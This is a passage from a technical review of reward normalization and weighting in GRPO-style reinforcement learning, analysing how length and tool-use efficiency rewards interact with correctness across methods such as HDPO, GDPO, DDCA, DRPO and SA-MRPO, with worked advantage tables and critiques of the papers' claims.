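The clearest evidence on heavy weights comes from the GRPO runs on mathematics problems in *GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on *DLER*. They trained three models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps, with sixteen rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any answer within 4,000 tokens, correct or not, earned a separate reward of 1. They ran GRPO mainly to compare it with their own algorithm, which normalizes each reward separately.

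On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps. Correctness dropped at the same time and then partly recovered. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again, while the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. The table shows accuracy and the share of answers over 4,000 tokens, before training and after GRPO.

| Model | AIME before | AIME after | MATH before | MATH after |
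|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 84.3% / 35.0% | 83.6% / 1.5% |
| 4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 94.6% / 11.3% | 93.9% / 0.8% |
| 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 93.6% / 26.0% | 94.1% / 0.5% |

The loss is mainly on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. On three others, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad Bench, all three models gained 0.2 to 5.1 points of accuracy. The comparison probably understates how much the length reward reduces accuracy, because it includes whatever the models gained from training on correctness. A run with the correctness reward alone would separate the two effects, but the paper's comparison doesn't include one.

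Liu and colleagues explain that length comes first because a model maximizes the easier of two rewards, whatever their weights. This describes the outcome well, but the advantage formula has no term for difficulty, so difficulty must affect the advantage indirectly.

The weight is part of the explanation. At λ = 1, the length reward counts as much as correctness from the first step, and its weight is ten times that in group A. The early spread in length is also large. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit on 35 percent of its MATH answers and 70 percent of its Olympiad Bench answers. If about half the answers to a prompt are within the limit, the variance of the length reward is close to 0.25, the maximum for a yes/no reward.

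The length target is also easy to reach. Stopping earlier satisfies the limit on every problem, so the updates from different prompts push in much the same direction, whereas getting more answers right may require something different for each problem. Once the model has learned to stop earlier, the length reward has little further effect. If 98 percent of answers are within the limit, 72 percent of groups of sixteen contain no overlong answer, and the length reward has no effect on those groups. Most of the training signal then comes from correctness, which would explain the recovery.

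### Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.25

Liu and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller length weights. They repeated the sweep with a gated reward, which the model earns only for correct answers within the length limit. The results below show accuracy on AIME after GRPO training and the share of answers over the limit. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of its answers exceeded the limit.

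| Length weight | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 56.5% / 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% |

In the ungated runs, halving the weight left the share of overlong answers almost unchanged. Only a weight of 0.25 raised the share noticeably, and it was still far below the 85.6 percent measured before training. Accuracy rose each time the weight went down. Each gain was about one point on a benchmark of 30 problems, so any single gain could be noise, but the gated runs have the same ordering.

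Normalization partly explains this insensitivity. For example, a group of sixteen answers might have eight right and eight wrong, with half of each within the limit.

| Length weight | Right, short | Right, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | +1.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 0.89 |
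| 0.25 | +1.21 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 | 0.20 |

The top row shows the tie that Yan and colleagues describe, in which long right answers and short wrong ones both have an advantage of zero. Any reduction in the weight breaks the tie, but the pressure on length falls less than proportionally. Cutting the weight by a quarter narrows the gap between short and long answers by only 15 percent, and halving it narrows the gap by 37 percent. At large weights, the length reward accounts for much of the standard deviation used as the divisor, so lowering the weight also shrinks the divisor.

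In groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, the weight cancels. These runs used dynamic sampling, but according to the settings, it filtered groups by total reward. These groups therefore stayed in the batch if some of their answers were too long. The hardest problems produce many all-wrong groups, and in those groups the pressure to give shorter answers was the same at every weight.

The yes/no target probably matters too. At full weight, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the limit about a fifth of the way through its run. If a smaller weight only slows this down, the final models will look alike.

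### What gating changes

Gating made a much larger difference than any change in the weight. At λ = 1, it raised the share of overlong AIME answers from 2.1 to 29.2 percent and accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent. A gated reward creates no pressure in a group where every answer is wrong, and it does not rank the wrong answers in a mixed group against each other, so it puts the least pressure on hard problems. On MATH, where most answers are right, gating raised the overlong share only from 0.5 to 2.7 percent.

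The weight also has a more predictable effect once the reward is gated. Cutting it from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong answers at every step on both benchmarks. Compared with the full weight, the reduction in overlong answers was 39 percent smaller on AIME, the harder benchmark, and 16 percent smaller on MATH. This pattern would arise if all-correct groups were more common among problems of MATH difficulty, since the weight has no influence in those groups.

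Liu and colleagues write that GRPO fails to turn the looser length constraint into meaningful gains in accuracy. This is true on average at equal weights, where the gated and ungated runs both score 68.3 percent over the five benchmarks, but not at smaller length weights. The gated runs average 70.4 percent at a length weight of 0.5 and 70.6 percent at 0.25, compared with 68.7 and 68.8 percent for the ungated runs.

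A heavy length reward does less harm if the model still has a lot to learn about the task. In another experiment, the same 7-billion-parameter model trained with a gated length reward on programming problems. Under GRPO, the share of tests it passed on the Apps benchmark rose from 28.1 to 67.2 percent, and the share of overlong answers fell from 73.9 to 5.2 percent.

### Sweeps with and without standard-deviation division

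According to the analysis, a small weight should have little effect if the method only subtracts the mean, but may have a large effect if it also divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues ran relevant sweeps, with three earlier methods as baselines for their own. All the methods used the same training problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a cap of 8,000 tokens.

ALP and HAPO divide by the standard deviation, but RLOO-LP does not. ALP deducts β times the group's pass rate for every token, in right and wrong answers alike. HAPO rewards or penalizes right answers according to the record length and also penalizes wrong answers that exceed it. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average results on four mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model used 4,119 tokens per answer.

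| Method | Divides by the standard deviation | Weight | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP | no | 0.1 | 69.2% | 2,649 |
| RLOO-LP | no | 0.4 | about 65% | 1,841 |
| ALP | yes | 0.000000001 per token | 67.9% | 2,170 |
| HAPO | yes | 0.01 | 59.6% | 1,717 |

With the length reward turned off (α = 0), RLOO still shortened the model's responses to 2,975 tokens, so some of the shortening does not come from that reward. Relative to that run, a weight of 0.1 cut length by 11 percent and accuracy by about 1.4 percent, and a weight of 0.4 cut length by 38 percent and accuracy by 7.1 percent. Both reductions grow with the weight, as one would expect if it works at full strength in every group.

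More surprisingly, the model trained with ALP ended up with shorter answers than RLOO-LP produced with a weight of 0.1. ALP's penalty for an answer of 8,000 tokens is at most 0.000008, against a reward of 1 for being right. In a mixed group, this penalty cannot shift an advantage by more than about 0.00003.

Li and colleagues also score each run against a baseline, the same method without a length reward. The score is the proportion of tokens saved, minus ten times the proportion of accuracy lost or plus three times the proportion gained. On GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, the ALP run scores 0.451, so it used 45 percent fewer tokens if accuracy did not change, and fewer still if accuracy fell. On AIME it scores −0.984, so accuracy must have fallen by at least 9.8 percent relative to the baseline, unless the answers got longer.

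Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong can account for both results, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges even a tiny penalty. The constant ε, which is added to the standard deviation before dividing, limits this effect when β is very small. If ε is 0.000001 and answer lengths in an all-correct group have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a β of 0.000000001 produces half the signal it would produce without ε. Raising β tenfold increases this to 91 percent.

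The two larger coefficients in the sweep, ten and a hundred times the smallest, did progressively worse, with average scores of −0.68 and −1.573 compared with −0.134. A possible reason is ε, a constant meant only to prevent division by zero. When the answers to a prompt become similar in length, ε weakens the signal from the smallest coefficient first. At a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the three coefficients, from smallest to largest, produce 9, 50 and 91 percent of the full signal. So at extremely small values, the coefficient's size again has some effect on the signal because of ε.

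HAPO fits the same pattern. At a weight of 0.01, it shortened answers more than RLOO-LP did at 0.4, and it reduced accuracy more. Raising the weight a hundredfold moved the score only from −1.08 to −1.6. The comparison is rough because HAPO's length score differs from the others. Li and colleagues also report the most accurate of five checkpoints from each run, and these checkpoints may come from different points in training. Even so, these runs are hard to reconcile with the claim that a mild penalty is always ineffective under GRPO.

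The weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model is a partial exception. With the smallest ALP coefficient, it scored only 0.06 on GSM8K and 0.016 on MATH-500. These scores could mean that the penalty had almost no effect, or that it shortened responses modestly but a small loss of accuracy offset the gain. A weaker model produces fewer all-correct groups on the same training problems, so a tiny penalty on right answers has fewer chances to affect training.

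The harm from larger weights also varied by model and benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO-LP at 0.4, AIME had by far the lowest score of the four benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, AIME had the highest score at that weight, and GSM8K and MATH-500 suffered more. If negative advantages mainly destroyed the reasoning needed for hard problems, we would expect AIME to suffer in both models.

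Chang and colleagues conclude from their GRPO runs with two heavy penalties that the coefficient is critical to the balance between accuracy and length. This is reasonable for penalties that large, but it does not carry over to small ones, as their derivation for all-correct groups implies.

### More weight can also raise accuracy

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that the first part of the reduction in length often leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it, whereas all the comparisons above treat brevity as reducing accuracy. They trained three small models with several methods and a range of weights, including RLOO-LP up to α = 1, and plotted accuracy against average length. In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked at an intermediate value, and then levelled off or fell.

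On AIME 2024, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model without a length penalty reached 19.5 percent with more than 12,000 tokens per answer, while the best ALP setting reached 24.7 percent with about 6,600. Truncation doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it remained when the evaluation limit for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was doubled to 64,000 tokens. Strong penalties still did worse when every run had the same computing time, so training on fewer tokens doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy at short lengths.

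The peak depends on the problems. On the harder AIME 2025, the same 4-billion-parameter model kept improving with length over the whole range, from 13.3 to 21.5 percent. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did the same, from 27.4 to 35.6 percent. A weight that improves accuracy on one benchmark can therefore reduce it on another, even for the same model. A large efficiency weight can also make training unreliable. One ALP run with β = 0.0001 failed partway through, but a second run with the same settings finished.

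Nohara and colleagues traced the decline in accuracy at long lengths to greater variation among answers. They sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common one was right more often as reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stalled. But longer reasoning also made individual answers differ more from the most common one. A developer who takes a majority vote over many samples may therefore want a smaller efficiency weight than one who uses a single answer.

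## Scoring efficiency separately from correctness

With a summed reward at λ = 0.1, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by 0.11 in the evenly split group A and by 2.68 in the all-correct group B. Several methods published since late 2025 avoid this disparity by not normalizing the correctness and efficiency rewards together. Most compute a separate advantage for each, then combine the two.

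### Two advantages and two losses

Yan and colleagues call their version Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO). For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample G rollouts and give each an accuracy reward, which is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the required format.
2. Subtract the group's mean accuracy reward and divide by its standard deviation. This accuracy advantage is ordinary GRPO over all G rollouts.
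3. Give each correct rollout a tool score of 1/(T + 1), where T is its number of tool calls.
4. Subtract the mean tool score of the correct rollouts and divide by their standard deviation. Wrong rollouts get an efficiency advantage of zero, and so does the whole group if fewer than two rollouts are correct.
5. Compute the clipped GRPO loss twice, once with each set of advantages, and add the two losses with weights w_acc and w_tool.

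Step 4 produces a *conditional advantage*, an efficiency advantage that compares correct rollouts only with each other:

$$A_i^{\text{eff}} = \frac{s_i - m}{\mathrm{sd}(s) + \varepsilon}$$

Here s_i is the economy score of a correct rollout, and m and sd(s) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all correct rollouts in the group.

Using two losses differs slightly from using one loss with a combined advantage, because each loss is clipped separately. Suppose training has already raised the probability of a token in a long correct answer past the upper clipping limit. The accuracy loss then has no gradient for the token, because the token's accuracy advantage is positive. The efficiency loss still pushes the probability back down, because the token's efficiency advantage is negative. A single loss with a positive combined advantage would have no gradient for the token. Keeping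 the losses separate therefore protects the efficiency signal from some of the clipping described earlier.

HDPO separates tool use from accuracy, but correctness and format still share one reward and one divisor. If all sixteen answers in a group are correct and one breaks the format, that answer gets an accuracy advantage of −3.87, although format is worth only 0.1.

### Groups A and B under HDPO

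The table applies the method to groups A and B, using their length scores instead of tool scores. The weights are Yan and colleagues', 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency. The table leaves out clipping, so the two advantages can be added together.

| Rollout | Efficiency advantage | Combined, group A | Combined, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,600 tokens | +1.34 | +1.20 | +0.20 |
| Right, 3,200 tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 | +0.07 |
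| Right, 4,800 tokens | −0.45 | +0.93 | −0.07 |
| Right, 6,400 tokens | −1.34 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | none in the group |

The shortest and longest correct answers now differ by 0.40 in both groups. Compared with a summed reward at λ = 0.1, the gap is 3.5 times as large in group A and less than a sixth as large in group B. In all-correct groups, HDPO weakens an efficiency signal that was very strong, although Yan and colleagues present it as a way to restore a signal that normalization has made negligible.

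Halving w_tool halves the gap in both groups, whereas halving λ would have left group B unchanged.

In a mixed group, HDPO mainly changes the size of the efficiency signal. Both HDPO and a summed reward with a gated bonus rank right answers by how far their efficiency is above or below the average for right answers. The summed reward multiplies that difference by λ/σ_R, which is 0.19 in group A, while HDPO multiplies it by w_tool/sd(s), which is 0.67. A summed reward with λ of about 0.4 would produce the same gap in group A as HDPO.

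The pressure towards efficiency is equally strong for each right answer, but group B has twice as many right answers. The average pressure over all the rollouts in a group is therefore proportional to the pass rate.

### How much of a curriculum this creates

Yan and colleagues argue that HDPO creates an implicit curriculum. Early in training, few groups have the two correct rollouts needed to compare efficiency, so accuracy dominates the update. As the model improves, more groups qualify, and the model learns to be more efficient without an explicit schedule.

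The effect is real but ends early. The table gives the average gap between a correct answer with an economy score of 0.8 and one with a score of 0.2, for groups of sixteen and the same spread of scores as before.

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Summed reward, λ = 0.1 | HDPO, weight 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.32 | 0.40 |

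Under HDPO, the gap reaches its full size once the model solves a prompt about 30% of the time. After that, the pressure to be efficient grows only because more rollouts are correct. A summed reward delays most of this pressure until the model solves the prompt nearly every time, so "first learn to be correct, then learn to be efficient" describes the summed reward better than it describes HDPO.

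An early phase without efficiency pressure is also unlikely, because Yan and colleagues removed prompts on which all eight trial rollouts failed. Even for a prompt with a true pass rate of one in eight, 61 percent of groups of sixteen rollouts contain at least two correct ones. The claim that the qualifying set is mostly empty at the start can therefore be true for only a minority of these prompts.

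### What the HDPO experiments compare

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, to use a Python interpreter, a text search and an image search. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations, leaving out any that had broken code or whose questions the base model could reliably answer without tools. For reinforcement learning they used about 5,000 prompts, of which 45 percent tested perception, 36 percent needed search, and the rest covered mathematics and general reasoning. They sampled sixteen rollouts per prompt and applied no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

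They report that the trained model, Metis, used tools 2 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent under standard GRPO. Accuracy went up as well:

| Tool weight | V\*Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
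| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 | 75.8 |

The weight of 0.15 is best or tied for best on every benchmark. Yan and colleagues explain that 0.10 is too weak to stop needless calls and that 0.20 discourages useful ones. The table can't confirm this because it reports accuracy but not tool use. Some of the peak at 0.15 may be chance, since they report no repeated runs and the 3.7-point drop on V\*Bench is surprisingly large for an increase in weight from 0.15 to 0.20.

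Yan and colleagues credit Metis's gains on mathematics to running code in the middle of its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with its low rate of tool use. Metis scored 65.2 percent on WeMath, compared with 38.8 percent for the untrained model. If Metis used tools on about 2 percent of WeMath questions too, code could have changed the result on only about 2 percent of them. The rest of the gain must then have come from something else, perhaps the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on accuracy.

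The more serious gap is that no baseline adds the tool reward to the accuracy reward. The GRPO run rewards accuracy alone, so the comparison shows that HDPO's tool reward works and can do so without hurting accuracy. The swamping argument implies that the same reward would have failed if added to the accuracy reward, but the comparison doesn't test this. The appendix doesn't include this baseline either, only the system prompt and more examples of the model's behaviour. A fair test would be to train on the same prompts with a summed reward at several weights, including one near 0.4, where the pressure in a group like A matches HDPO's.

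### Normalizing each reward over the whole group

*GDPO*, by Liu and colleagues, also normalizes each reward separately, but over all rollouts in the group, correct and incorrect. It then takes a weighted sum of the normalized rewards, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. This second normalization keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

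Liu and colleagues object to the summed reward for a different reason than Yan and colleagues do. They say that GRPO collapses different outcomes into the same signal. In a group of two rollouts with two yes/no rewards, if one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using a standard deviation that divides by G − 1). If the second rollout earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. But the collapse in this example comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which in a group of two leaves only the sign of the difference. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives ±0.5 and ±1, which also distinguishes the cases. In larger groups, GDPO does produce many more distinct advantages than GRPO with or without the division. Whether that is useful depends on the developer's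 goal, since someone who truly wants to maximize the sum of the rewards should want two rollouts with equal sums to get equal advantages.

Their tool-calling experiment provides better evidence for separate normalization. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. GDPO reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO. GRPO without the division learned correctness as well as GDPO did, but its format reward failed to converge. A reward with a small range can therefore be learned poorly alongside one with a large range, with or without the division. But separate normalization also raises the effective weight of the small reward, so giving the format reward a larger weight might have achieved the same result.

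On mathematics with a length limit, GDPO beat GRPO by up to 6.3 points on AIME while keeping more answers short.

Batch normalization brings back part of the problem that separate normalization removes. Suppose every prompt has an ungated length reward with a weight of 0.15, and length is unrelated to correctness. If every group is mixed, the batch's standard deviation is about 1, and the advantages of two answers with economy scores of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 0.40. If only one group in ten is mixed, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the gap grows to 1.15. If no groups are mixed, the weight cancels out. HDPO has no batch normalization, so its gap stays at 0.40.

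### Should wrong answers count in the efficiency average?

A gated term gives wrong answers an efficiency reward of zero. Yan and colleagues warn that including these zeros in the average inflates the advantage of every right answer, however wasteful. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, warn that the same zeros make GRPO over-penalize right answers. Both warnings are correct, because the first paper uses a bonus and the second uses a penalty.

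In Group A, right answers get bonuses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the bonus version, and penalties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the penalty version. Wrong answers get zero in both. The table lists the efficiency advantage before weighting.

| Rollout | Right answers only | Bonus, all eight | Penalty, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,600 tokens | +1.34 | +1.86 | +0.17 |
| Right, 3,200 tokens | +0.45 | +1.18 | −0.51 |
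| Right, 4,800 tokens | −0.45 | +0.51 | −1.18 |
| Right, 6,400 tokens | −1.34 | −0.17 | −1.86 |
| Wrong (four of them) | 0 | −0.85 | +0.85 |

Wrong answers get an efficiency score of zero, which is the worst possible score when right answers earn a bonus and the best when they receive a penalty. The bonus therefore adds 0.85 to the average right answer's accuracy advantage, and the penalty subtracts 0.85. The gap between the shortest and longest right answers is 2.03 in both cases, compared with 2.68 when only right answers count. Including the wrong answers thus shrinks this gap by a quarter, but its main effect is to make correctness count for more with a bonus and less with a penalty.

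How much this matters depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.15, the bonus widens the average gap between right and wrong answers in group A from 2.00 to 2.25, while the penalty narrows it to 1.75. At 0.75, the penalty puts the longest right answer slightly below the wrong ones.

With a summed reward, which is the case Peng and colleagues analyse, the problem is much smaller. A right answer of L_i tokens earns 1 − βL_i, where β is the penalty per token. If the right answers average L̄ tokens, its reward minus the group mean is

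$$(1-p) - \beta\,(L_i - p\bar L) = (1-p)(1-\beta\bar L) - \beta\,(L_i - \bar L)$$

Peng and colleagues use the form on the left. They object that it compares the answer's length with pL̄, a baseline that wrong answers dilute, and that this stops the model from distinguishing necessary reasoning from padding. But the form on the right still compares the length with the true average L̄. The wrong answers affect only the first term, which is the same for every right answer. In group A, with a penalty weight of 0.1, they lower each right answer's advantage by 0.025 before the division. Dilution becomes serious mainly at large weights, or when a method normalizes the penalty separately.

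### Reducing the pressure on hard problems

Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), proposed by Peng and colleagues, compares lengths only among correct answers, as HDPO does. It scores each length with the same logistic curve as RLOO-LP and subtracts the average score of the other correct answers. It then multiplies the result by the group's pass rate, which weakens the length penalty on hard problems, and subtracts a weighted version of this length advantage from the accuracy advantage. DDCA does not divide either advantage by a standard deviation at the end.

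The pressure on each right answer falls more slowly than the pass rate, because comparing the answer with the average of the other right answers enlarges its deviation by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of right answers. In a group of eight, multiplying this by the pass rate gives a combined factor of 1.14 when all eight answers are right and 0.5 when two are. The pass rate falls fourfold between these cases, while the pressure falls by a little more than half.

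Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which earlier reinforcement learning had improved.

| Training | GSM8K (easy) | AIME 2025 (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 1,700 | 31.1% / 8,301 |
| RLOO, correctness only | 87.2% / 1,424 | 30.8% / 7,994 |
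| GRPO, summed length penalty | 77.2% / 224 | 27.5% / 6,437 |
| DDCA | 86.9% / 672 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

DDCA shortened answers to the easy problems by 60 percent without losing accuracy. It shortened answers to the hard ones by 26 percent but lost 1.3 points of accuracy. With the other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answers on GSM8K shrank by only 28 percent. That model's average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 65.0 to 68.5 percent, but correctness-only training alone raised it to 68.1 percent.

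Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems and too harsh on hard ones. In their own experiment, however, the summed penalty shortened one model's answers by 87 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on AIME, and it reduced accuracy far more on GSM8K. It shortened the other model's answers by 75 and 16 percent. The summed penalty under GRPO therefore had a strong effect on easy problems, as the analysis of all-correct groups predicts. They describe the penalty's coefficient as small but don't give its value, so the result can't show how a weight of 0.1 would behave.

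Peng and colleagues ran their ablations on the DeepSeek model. Removing the pass-rate factor lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5 to 21.9 percent and left accuracy on the easier MATH-500 unchanged. This supports keeping the factor, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. When wrong answers were included in the length average, MATH-500 answers grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a weaker efficiency signal. That explanation fits the smaller gaps between right answers in the table for group A, but not their earlier claim that dilution over-penalizes right answers.

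### Positive weights for every right answer

*DRPO*, by Li and colleagues, drops the group-relative advantage. It splits the rollouts into correct and incorrect sets and gives each its own term in the objective. The first term raises the average log-probability per token of the correct rollouts, with larger weights for short ones. The second lowers the probability of the incorrect rollouts, concentrating on those the model is most likely to produce. A constraint limits how far each update can move the model.

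The weight of a right answer is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\kappa)}{\text{average of } \exp(s/\kappa) \text{ over the right answers}}$$

where s is the linear length score used in groups A and B, and κ controls how strongly the method prefers short answers. Li and colleagues derive this formula by looking for the distribution of right answers that earns the highest length score without moving too far from the model's current distribution.

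In group A, κ = 1 gives the four right answers weights of 1.32, 1.08, 0.88 and 0.72. With κ = 0.1, the weights are 3.46, 0.47, 0.06 and 0.01. Group B has the same scores and so the same weights, because wrong answers don't enter the formula. No weight can be negative, which Li and colleagues wanted because a long right answer in their example had a negative advantage. But keeping the weights positive matters less than they suggest, for the same reason that adding a constant to every advantage matters little. The weights always average 1, and the preference for brevity comes from the differences between them.

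In the main result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its GSM8K answers by 77 percent and lost 1.1 percent of its accuracy. The next-best method shortened answers by 68 percent and lost 4.3 percent.

### Changing the balance as training proceeds

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and adjust the weights during training. Their method, SA-MRPO, dates from August 2026. For each reward k it computes a saturation level u_k, the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and replaces the weight w_k with

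$$w_k\,(1 - u_k)^{\gamma}$$

A reward that is already close to its maximum therefore counts for less. With an average correctness of 0.6, an average length reward of 0.95 and γ = 0.75, the length reward's weight relative to correctness falls to about a fifth of what the developer set.

With a correctness-gated bonus, the rule would instead shift weight toward the bonus. A gated bonus can never exceed the correctness reward of the same rollout, so its average is never higher and it never appears more saturated. At a pass rate of 0.9 and an average economy score of 0.5 among right answers, the rule would multiply the bonus's weight relative to correctness by about 3.6. Wang and colleagues used a reward that depends on length alone, and they acknowledge that unused range is not the same as room for improvement. A linear length score reaches its maximum only for an empty answer.

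In the first experiments, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where SA-MRPO scored 16.5 percent and GDPO 11.5 percent. SA-MRPO exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never in more than 1.7 percent of answers. A second set of runs, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, included ordinary GRPO. The table shows averages across four mathematics benchmarks and two or three training runs per method.

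| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO, summed reward | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Here separate normalization beats the summed reward on both accuracy and length, a comparison the HDPO paper lacks. The result doesn't, however, support the claim that correctness swamps the length reward. Training with the summed reward shortened answers by 62 percent, so the length reward clearly had an effect, but accuracy suffered. SA-MRPO used about as many tokens as GRPO and was 16.7 points more accurate.

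CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor. It divides the centred total by the square root of the sum of the entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. The matrix leaves out rewards that do not vary in the group. In group A, at λ = 0.1, correctness and the bonus have a correlation of 0.85, so the divisor is √(2 + 2 × 0.85) ≈ 1.92. In group B, only the bonus varies, so the divisor is 1.

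The shortest and longest right answers then differ by 0.03 in group A and 0.06 in group B, so the ratio between the groups drops from 23 to about 2. The weight no longer cancels in all-correct groups, because the divisor doesn't shrink with it. But within group A, the bonus is exactly as small relative to correctness as it was under GRPO, because the whole group still shares one positive divisor.

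Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming with seven rewards, including 0.6 for passing every test and up to 0.2 for correct programs that run faster than a reference solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 24.1 percent of programs passed all tests on LeetCodeDataset, compared with 15.8 percent for GRPO and 16.2 percent for GDPO. Of the passing programs, 51.4 percent ran faster than the reference, compared with 44.7 percent for GRPO and 41.3 percent for GDPO. The speed results rest on few programs, because the test set has 228 problems and only about 55 of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs passed. The smallest model had the highest speed score in the study, 67.9 percent, but only about nine of its programs passed.

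### Small differences at full size

HDPO still divides by a standard deviation, so it magnifies trivial differences in efficiency, as a summed reward does in all-correct groups. If a group of eight has only two right answers, which take 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, their efficiency advantages are +1 and −1, and the gap between them is 0.30 after weighting by 0.15. With a summed reward at λ = 0.1, the gap would be about 0.0003.

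HDPO extends this problem to every group with at least two correct answers, although the weight on efficiency limits the damage. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and seven make one tool call while the eighth makes two, the eighth's advantage is −0.40 under HDPO and −2.65 under a summed reward.

The problem is less frequent with tool calls, because rollouts with the same number of calls tie and get zero. But if the only two correct rollouts make ten and eleven calls, they also get +1 and −1, although their tool scores differ by less than 0.01. DDCA has the same weakness, because it standardizes lengths before applying the logistic curve. DRPO avoids it by using the raw length score. With κ = 0.1 and a cap of 8,000 tokens, its weights for answers of 2,000 and 2,010 tokens differ by about 1 percent. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation would also help.

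### Rankings that depart from the stated reward

With the summed reward R = c + λe, one unit of efficiency counts as much as λ units of correctness in every group. Normalizing the two rewards separately makes their relative weight depend on how much each varies within the group, which can reverse the order of two rollouts.

Suppose eight of sixteen answers are right, and every answer except one of the right ones is within a length limit. The length reward has a weight of 0.75 and is ungated, so wrong answers can get it too. The total reward is 1 for the long right answer and 0.75 for a short wrong one. Under GDPO, the accuracy advantages are +1 and −1, but because the length reward barely varies, the long answer gets a length advantage of −3.87 and every other answer gets +0.26. The weighted sum of the two advantages is −1.90 for the long right answer and −0.81 for each short wrong one. Batch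 normalization rescales these sums without changing their order, so the wrong answers still rank higher. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two rollouts have the same total reward and GDPO gives the higher advantage to the one with the lower correctness score.

A conditional advantage makes such reversals much harder, because wrong answers get no credit for being short. In a group of sixteen with uniform formatting, HDPO can rank a right answer below a wrong one only if the efficiency weight exceeds about 0.68, far above the 0.15 that Yan and colleagues use. Even at 0.15, a right answer can still get a negative advantage. This happens in every all-correct group whose rollouts differ in efficiency, and it can happen to a single inefficient rollout when at least thirteen of the sixteen are correct.

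## Keeping one reward and changing how it is scaled

If each rollout in a group has a single total reward, and these rewards are all divided by the same positive number, the rollouts rank in the order set by the stated reward. Several remedies change only the divisor, while others change when or how the efficiency term enters. The examples use groups A and B again, with a gated bonus and λ = 0.1 unless stated otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, the advantages of the shortest and longest right answers differ by 0.11 in the evenly split group A and by 2.68 in the all-correct group B.

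### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The simplest change is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is then R_i − μ, and the difference in advantage between the shortest and longest right answers is 0.06 in both groups.

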